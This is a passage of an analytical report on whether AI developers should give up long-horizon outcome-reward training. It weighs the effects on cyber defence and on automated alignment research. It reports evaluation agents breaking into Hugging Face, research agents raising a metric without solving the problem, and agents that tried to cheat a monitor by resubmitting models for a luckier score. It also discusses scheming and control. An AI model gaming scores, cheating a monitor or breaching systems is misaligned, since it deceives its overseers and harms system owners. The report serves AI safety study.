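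The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

Claude found about 60 possible flaws for every one that maintainers are known to have repaired. If a restricted agent had found only a tenth as many, that would still be six times the number known to have been repaired. By this crude calculation, open-source projects might lose little protection in the short run. But a weaker agent would tend to miss the subtlest flaws, which could be the ones a skilled attacker would use. It might also send more false reports to maintainers, who already receive large numbers of poor reports written by AI, and some of whom have asked Anthropic to slow down.

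On average, maintainers take two weeks to repair a serious flaw that Mythos has found, and users then have to install the repair. The convention is to keep a flaw secret for 90 days to allow time for both. Attackers may need much less time. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, said that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from months to minutes, according to R&D World. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and is a Glasswing partner, so his claim is better taken as a reason for concern than as a measurement.

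Companies can repair their own code faster than open-source projects can, because they don't have to wait for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. Losing better agents would therefore hurt these companies sooner.

A restricted developer could still help with repairs. Once somebody has confirmed a flaw, fixing it looks much like ordinary software repair, which models trained in short episodes do well. People would still have to check the result. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme covers more than 30 open-source projects, and engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and write repairs with the maintainers.

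Defenders can also remove opportunities for attack without finding every flaw. In October, Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects. After one of the resulting reports, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, put about 20% of its code out of reach of users who haven't logged in, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. This protects against both known and undiscovered flaws in that code, so defenders depend less on having a better agent than the attacker has.

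### How fast the ability grew

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had shortened to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, every time, so these tests can no longer measure its limit. Six tasks is a small sample, and for some of them AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long a person would need.

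AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks, called ranges. A later version of Mythos completed a 32-step range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports AISI's observation that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The ranges are easier to attack than real networks because they are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

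The earlier middle estimate was that the restriction would cut a model's time horizon to a quarter. If every step has the same chance of success, that has the same effect as making the task four times as long. Mythos's 60% success rate on the 32-step range would then fall to

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13,$$

or about one attempt in eight. A defensive job of the same length and difficulty would suffer the same fall.

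### If every developer accepted the restriction

Attack and defence would both get weaker, but not necessarily equally. A defender can run an agent on a private copy of its own system as often as it likes. An agent with a 13% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 67% of the time. An intruder in a live network may set off an alarm with each failure, so the loss of reliability could hurt attackers more.

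But attackers can choose among many targets, so an agent that succeeds 13% of the time would still break into about 13 of 100 undefended networks. Attackers searching public code for flaws can also work on a private copy, just as defenders do. And criminals or foreign governments could ignore the restriction and add long-horizon RL to an open-weight model, while law-abiding defenders could not.

A shared restriction would also leave some old flaws in place for longer. R&D World mentions a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such a flaw does no harm as long as nobody knows about it, but defenders can't be sure that nobody does. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use models like Mythos to catch most flaws before they release their software, and that the dangerous period is now, when AI finds flaws quickly and people repair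 them slowly. If that is right, a shared restriction would delay both some of the danger and the safer period after it. It wouldn't remove the present danger, because it covers only new training and Mythos-class models already exist.

### If only one developer accepted it

Most defenders would lose little, because they could switch to a rival's agent. The restricted developer would lose more, because it would have to either protect its own systems, including its model weights, with weaker agents or pay a rival for better ones.

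A restricted developer would also be unable to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing helps defenders because they get a model before attackers have anything as good. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, defenders have roughly 120 days. If reviewers take 30 days to confirm a flaw and maintainers take another 14 to repair it, users have 76 days left to install the repair. If the flaw waits 150 days for a reviewer, the head start ends before review begins. A restricted developer ten months behind the frontier would offer defenders a model about six months after attackers could download a similar one.

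### Is limited release enough?

Limited release probably captures much of the benefit, because one repair in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. In June, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Defenders can also benefit without using the strongest model directly. By October, Claude Security was using Mythos to scan business customers' code without requiring special vetting, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI works in a similar way through 16 large security companies.

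Organisations that have their own software but no security staff or business subscription, such as small hospitals and local governments, are the most likely to miss out. Fixes to shared programs would protect them only partly, and only if someone installed the fixes.

Limited release also does not address some of the risks that motivate the restriction. It keeps a model away from criminals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse.

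A developer could accept the restriction for its general models and make an exception for one that it offers only to defenders. That would preserve much of the defensive benefit, but it would be worrying. To confirm that a flaw is real, an agent often has to show that someone could exploit it, so rewarding this work also trains the agent to attack.

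## Does automated alignment research need such agents?

Researchers could probably automate much of alignment research without agents trained with outcome rewards on long tasks, but the work would go more slowly and need more supervision. The restriction would most affect experiments that an agent runs by itself for days. It would have little effect, at least for now, on interpreting results, because agents trained with outcome rewards also do that badly.

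### The plan and its difficulty

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives the usual reason for automating safety research, which is to help it keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Carlsmith makes the same case in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If AI greatly speeds up work on capabilities while safety work still depends on a few slow human researchers, the safety work will fall behind. He wants developers to aim first for AI that matches the best human experts at every part of alignment research, with people still supervising it.

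*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated alignment research might proceed. Human researchers and current agents look for ways to align the next generation of agents. They then estimate the probability that the new agents are scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough and the evidence for it is good enough, the developer uses the new agents to help align the generation after that.

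The agents that are best at running experiments today very probably learned to do so from outcome rewards on long tasks. If the safety argument against such training is right, the training also makes them more likely to cheat. Cheating is unusually harmful in alignment research because a faked result could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model. A developer that gives up the training avoids some of that risk but has less capable research agents.

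### Five kinds of work

The severity of this dilemma depends on which parts of the research need such agents. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. The worst are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The table applies this distinction to the main kinds of alignment research. The lengths and the last column are rough judgments.

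| Work | Typical length | Can people check it? | Could a restricted model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Minutes to hours | Usually, by running it | Mostly |
| Running a series of experiments | Hours to weeks | Partly, since a finished run may still be a pointless one | Short series, or long ones in a fixed workflow |
| Proposing ideas | Minutes to hours | Only by trying them | Probably |
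| Judging what results show | Hours to weeks | Often not | About as well as today's unrestricted agents |
| Conceptual work, such as defining deception | Weeks to years | Only by argument | Unclear, but there is little outcome to reward |

Judging results includes deciding, for example, whether a model that passes honesty tests will also be honest with customers, which nobody can settle by running a program. Carlsmith thinks most of the research his first goal requires is experimental, and that people can check it about as well as they check biology or physics. He is more worried about conceptual work, where the only test is to think about an argument and see whether it still seems right.

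### A score that rose without solving the problem

Anthropic tested automated researchers on a crisp task in April 2026. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, much as people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student's full ability} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

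If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with perfect training, a student that reaches 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and that Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, and the model and training cost $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

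However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried to use the method in production. The agents had improved their assigned metric on two small models without finding a method that worked more widely. People discovered this only because someone tested the method elsewhere.

### Ten failures and a leaderboard

Anthropic's next experiment tested more carefully for this problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

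The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. Read the survey, a shared forum and a leaderboard of earlier results.
2. Choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Get the code approved by a monitor, which is another copy of Claude.
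4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result.

The rules forbade the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using any test data. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes a method that does well on one test but neglects another. If a method scores 40%, 40% and 5% on three tests, the ordinary average is 28% but the geometric mean is only 20%.

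For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further checks kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a task closer to a developer's real problem, which was to improve the alignment of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a version that scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the measure covers only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such improvements last through a lot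 of further RL on other tasks.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try something, look at the result and improve it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, a problem the people might have fixed after one test. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation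 of two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was.

The comparison of research directions is fairer. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point, with about equal results. On problems with good tests, current agents apparently don't need an expert to tell them where to begin.

### Could a restricted model have done this?

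Nobody has repeated the experiment with a restricted model, and Claude Opus 4.8 had very probably learned from outcomes on long tasks. But much of the persistence came from the scaffold. Every cycle started in a fresh session, and the agent learned about earlier attempts from a memory file, the forum and the leaderboard. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on flattery, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate test, removing the survey of earlier research lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison rests on single runs, so the size of these losses is uncertain.

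More attempts could make up for some of a less reliable model's failures. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs at most $960, not counting training. If a restricted model completed only half as many cycles, running it for twice as long would cost another $960, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

More attempts would help much less if each one took a week. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs just to observe them. Long-horizon RL would be most useful for this research, which would also be slow and expensive for everyone.

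### Two rejected papers

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model learned on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and additional money for computing. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

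The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and making their results reproducible. People stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the scaffold. Nine of eleven experts surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

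The agents' main weakness was deciding what to do next. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half their Claude budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by making smaller claims and adding warnings, rather than starting again with better data.

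Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold had nearly all the same problems, so they are less likely to be due to a quirk of one model or scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models.

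These results can support either side of the argument about the restriction. Outcome rewards had not taught these agents when to abandon a bad approach, so a developer that gave up those rewards might lose little in open-ended research. But training on even longer tasks might teach agents this skill, and the developer would then miss that improvement.

An overseer could also have corrected some of the mistakes as they happened. For example, an overseer could have seen before the paper was finished that five hours of exploration was too little when the plan allowed 42. Process rewards might teach agents to avoid such mistakes, though they would help less with choosing the right new approach.

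### Christiano's case for short steps

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, thinks the most promising way to build trustworthy systems that exceed human ability is to combine many steps of written reasoning. Suppose the question is whether a training method makes a model honest or only teaches it to pass honesty tests. One copy of a model could list what the tests measure, another could look for lies the tests would miss, a third could design a new test, and a fourth could combine the answers. The developer would then train the model to produce similar answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model.

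For that training step, Christiano prefers process rewards to imitation because he thinks they are about as safe and that imitation damages performance. But he still thinks there is a good chance that process rewards won't be competitive, in which case developers would need new techniques or a careful way to use outcomes.

The August experiment gives him some support, since short sessions linked by written notes made steady progress for two days. But each cycle ended in a reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting up a problem works as well without one, because some pieces will still need difficult judgments and nobody has a good method for combining uncertain answers.

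Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model isn't scheming. The developer starts at 50% and treats each study as halving the odds. After ten independent studies, the odds of scheming are 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the studies are worthless if it is. The real risk is then about

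$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10,$$

a hundred times higher, even though every study was carried out correctly. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistake like this.

That is a serious problem for Christiano's approach, but it isn't an argument for outcome rewards. An agent trained on long tasks would have to combine the same evidence, and its developer would have no better way to check the answer.

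### Byrnes on discovery

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects advanced AI to learn somewhat as the brain does, thinks process rewards would make such a system nearly useless for important work. He argues that the overseer would have to recognise the one useful proposal among thousands that look similar to advance a project. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane wants to ask a supplier how it tempers its bolts. This could be an excellent question or a waste of time, and only someone who has followed the whole project can tell which.

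He sees a particular difficulty with gathering information. A good researcher looks for whatever will resolve their own confusion, but the overseer can't see what the AI is confused about, so the AI learns to ask for information that the overseer would expect a confused researcher to want. The overseer could avoid both problems by redoing most of the project, but then there would be little point in using the AI.

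One reply is that an agent can still learn by trial and error while it works, even if its training is restricted. The agents in August read the results of every earlier attempt and used them to choose the next one. A model trained only with process rewards could do that too, and the overseer could read the same notes. The restriction only prevents a successful attempt from changing the model's weights.

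Using such notes well is a skill, though, and responding to a disappointing result is much like the error recovery that Zhu and colleagues' agents learned through RL. The August experiment is also a weak test of discovery. The agents mostly followed the existing literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the two new methods scored as well or better on the original tests, but in the simulated conversations one did much better and the other did worse.

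Byrnes's argument seems strongest for long projects where most of the important reasoning stays in the researcher's head. He warns that it may not apply to language models, which write out much of their reasoning. He also agrees that process rewards prevent one important problem, in which training gradually strengthens harmful behaviour that nobody noticed. But he objects that they sacrifice too much capability and still allow misalignment to arise in other ways.

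### Carlsmith on whether anyone could trust the results

Even a very capable automated researcher is useless for safety if people can't tell whether its work is sound. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but only if people can evaluate the research, the systems either aren't scheming or can't do damage by scheming, and developers give the work enough time and money. He would automate experiments first. People could then use large numbers of cheap experiments to find out which methods of supervision work, and use those methods to check conceptual research.

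Researchers could take a field where experts know the right answers, have one AI argue for a true claim and another for a false one, and see whether a non-expert can tell which is true. They could also train a model on easy problems, check whether it behaves well on somewhat harder ones, and use the results to predict how it will behave on problems that nobody can check.

Carlsmith thinks the restriction could help automated alignment research. The field's goal is distant, but each system working on it could have a limited task and a short-term target. Such systems would have less reason to scheme, and he mentions process rewards and the approach tested in *MONA* as ways to build them.

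Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, even about systems that aren't scheming. Any system trained on human approval will tend to make mistakes that people don't notice, because training removes the ones they do notice. This applies equally to process rewards and to outcome rewards that depend on a human verdict. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, people might discover them only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

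Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that RL on checkable tasks will produce good judgment on uncheckable ones. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can tell good writing from bad and train models on the difference. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, long-horizon RL will do little for the hardest part of alignment research, and developers will lose little there by giving it up.

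Leike similarly reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic made little progress on supervising hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on it for much of 2025. But he doesn't think this necessarily blocks automated alignment research.

Chen and colleagues found a modest reason for confidence. Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from this cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor would have missed any cheating it couldn't recognise.

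### Asking a text predictor for future research

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests getting research from a pretrained model without rewarding it, by having it predict the alignment research that people will do in the future. That research should be more advanced than today's. A researcher might give the model the title page of a paper dated 2035 and let it write the rest.

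This would satisfy the restriction completely, and the model would have no reward to pursue. The authors thought it reasonable to try early on to help human researchers, but saw several challenges in getting powerful research this way safely. One is that an AI may write many of the papers of 2035, so an accurate prediction could imitate an untrustworthy AI.

The model also can't supply results for experiments that nobody has run, because any numbers it put in a results table would be invented. So the method could help with ideas and arguments, which someone would still have to test, but not with the long experiments where restricted developers would be weakest. None of the experiments described here tested the method. A simple trial could give a pretrained model the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues used and have the same experts review what it wrote.

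### Unrestricted agents for safety work only

A developer could try to keep the benefit by training some agents with long-horizon outcome rewards and using them only for safety research. This is appealing because the public would accept the risk only where doing so improved safety.

The line between the two kinds of research would be difficult to maintain because they use the same skills. As *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out, many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging code and preparing training data. The system that Chen and colleagues built optimizes whatever scores it is given. Somebody could replace its honesty tests with programming tests in an afternoon, and the system would then be one for making models more capable.

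Some projects are both safety and capabilities research. The April experiment studied how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, but its measure of success was how much more ability the student showed. A developer behind its rivals would be tempted to classify much of this work as safety research. Critics have already made this complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait.

The dangerous agents would also still exist under the exemption. Limiting how a company uses its agents would not prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and neither would releasing them only to defenders. If the developer trained its commercial models on recordings of the exempt agents, those models could also learn the agents' abilities by imitation.

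Clear rules would help with some of this. The developer could keep the exempt agents on isolated computers, publish a list of permitted projects, let outside inspectors read the logs, and ban training other models on the recordings. These rules would work best for projects like the August experiment, which have fixed tests and a short cycle. But restricted models could probably do much of that work already. The developer would most want an exemption for long, open-ended research, where inspectors would find it hardest to judge what the agents were doing.

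It would be safer to do the safety research with the agents the developer already has, which the restriction allows, until they go out of date. Hubinger, of Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", so the risk of using them may be tolerable.

### Would slower progress make up for slower safety research?

The restriction would slow the growth of AI's abilities as well as research on its safety, so researchers would have more time. What matters is how much safety work they finish before dangerous systems arrive. If those systems are a distance $D$ away, capability advances at pace $c$, and safety research advances at pace $s$, the amount finished is

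$$s \times \frac{D}{c}.$$

A shared restriction therefore helps if it slows capability by a larger percentage than it slows safety research.

Suppose dangerous systems would take six years to arrive at the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. At twice that pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, they would arrive in three years. If every developer accepted the restriction and lost half the help it gets from AI, the earlier figures imply progress at 1.6 times the old pace, and the systems would arrive in 3.75 years. The table shows how many years' worth of safety research, measured at the old pace, would be finished before the systems arrive. The paces for safety research are invented.

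| How much AI helps safety research | Pace without restriction | Pace with restriction | Finished without restriction | Finished if all developers are restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |
| As much as it helps capability | 2.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| As much, but mostly through long-horizon agents | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 years | 4.5 years |

The first case seems to fit the present evidence best. Agents are good at improving a score, which helps capability research more than alignment research because capability research has more good scores to improve. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that this difference may be permanent, because developers can always use revenue to tell whether AI has become more capable but must rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether it is aligned. Chen and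 colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, for much the same reason.

But Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, so extra AI researchers might be more useful for alignment. If long-horizon agents learned to run alignment experiments well for weeks, the third case would become more likely and the restriction would do more harm than good.

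The calculation is much worse for a developer that acts alone. Its rivals would still reach dangerous systems in three years, so it would gain no time. In the three cases, it would finish 3.3, 4.8 and 3.6 years' worth of research, in each case less than it would have finished without the restriction. Its rivals could also do safety research, but they would be studying the systems it had declined to build.

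The restriction may also change how much safety research is needed. If restricted systems have less reason to deceive people, making them safe may take less research, and the restriction could be worthwhile even in the third case. But if developers made up for the lost ability with much larger pretrained models, researchers might have just as much work to do and no extra time.
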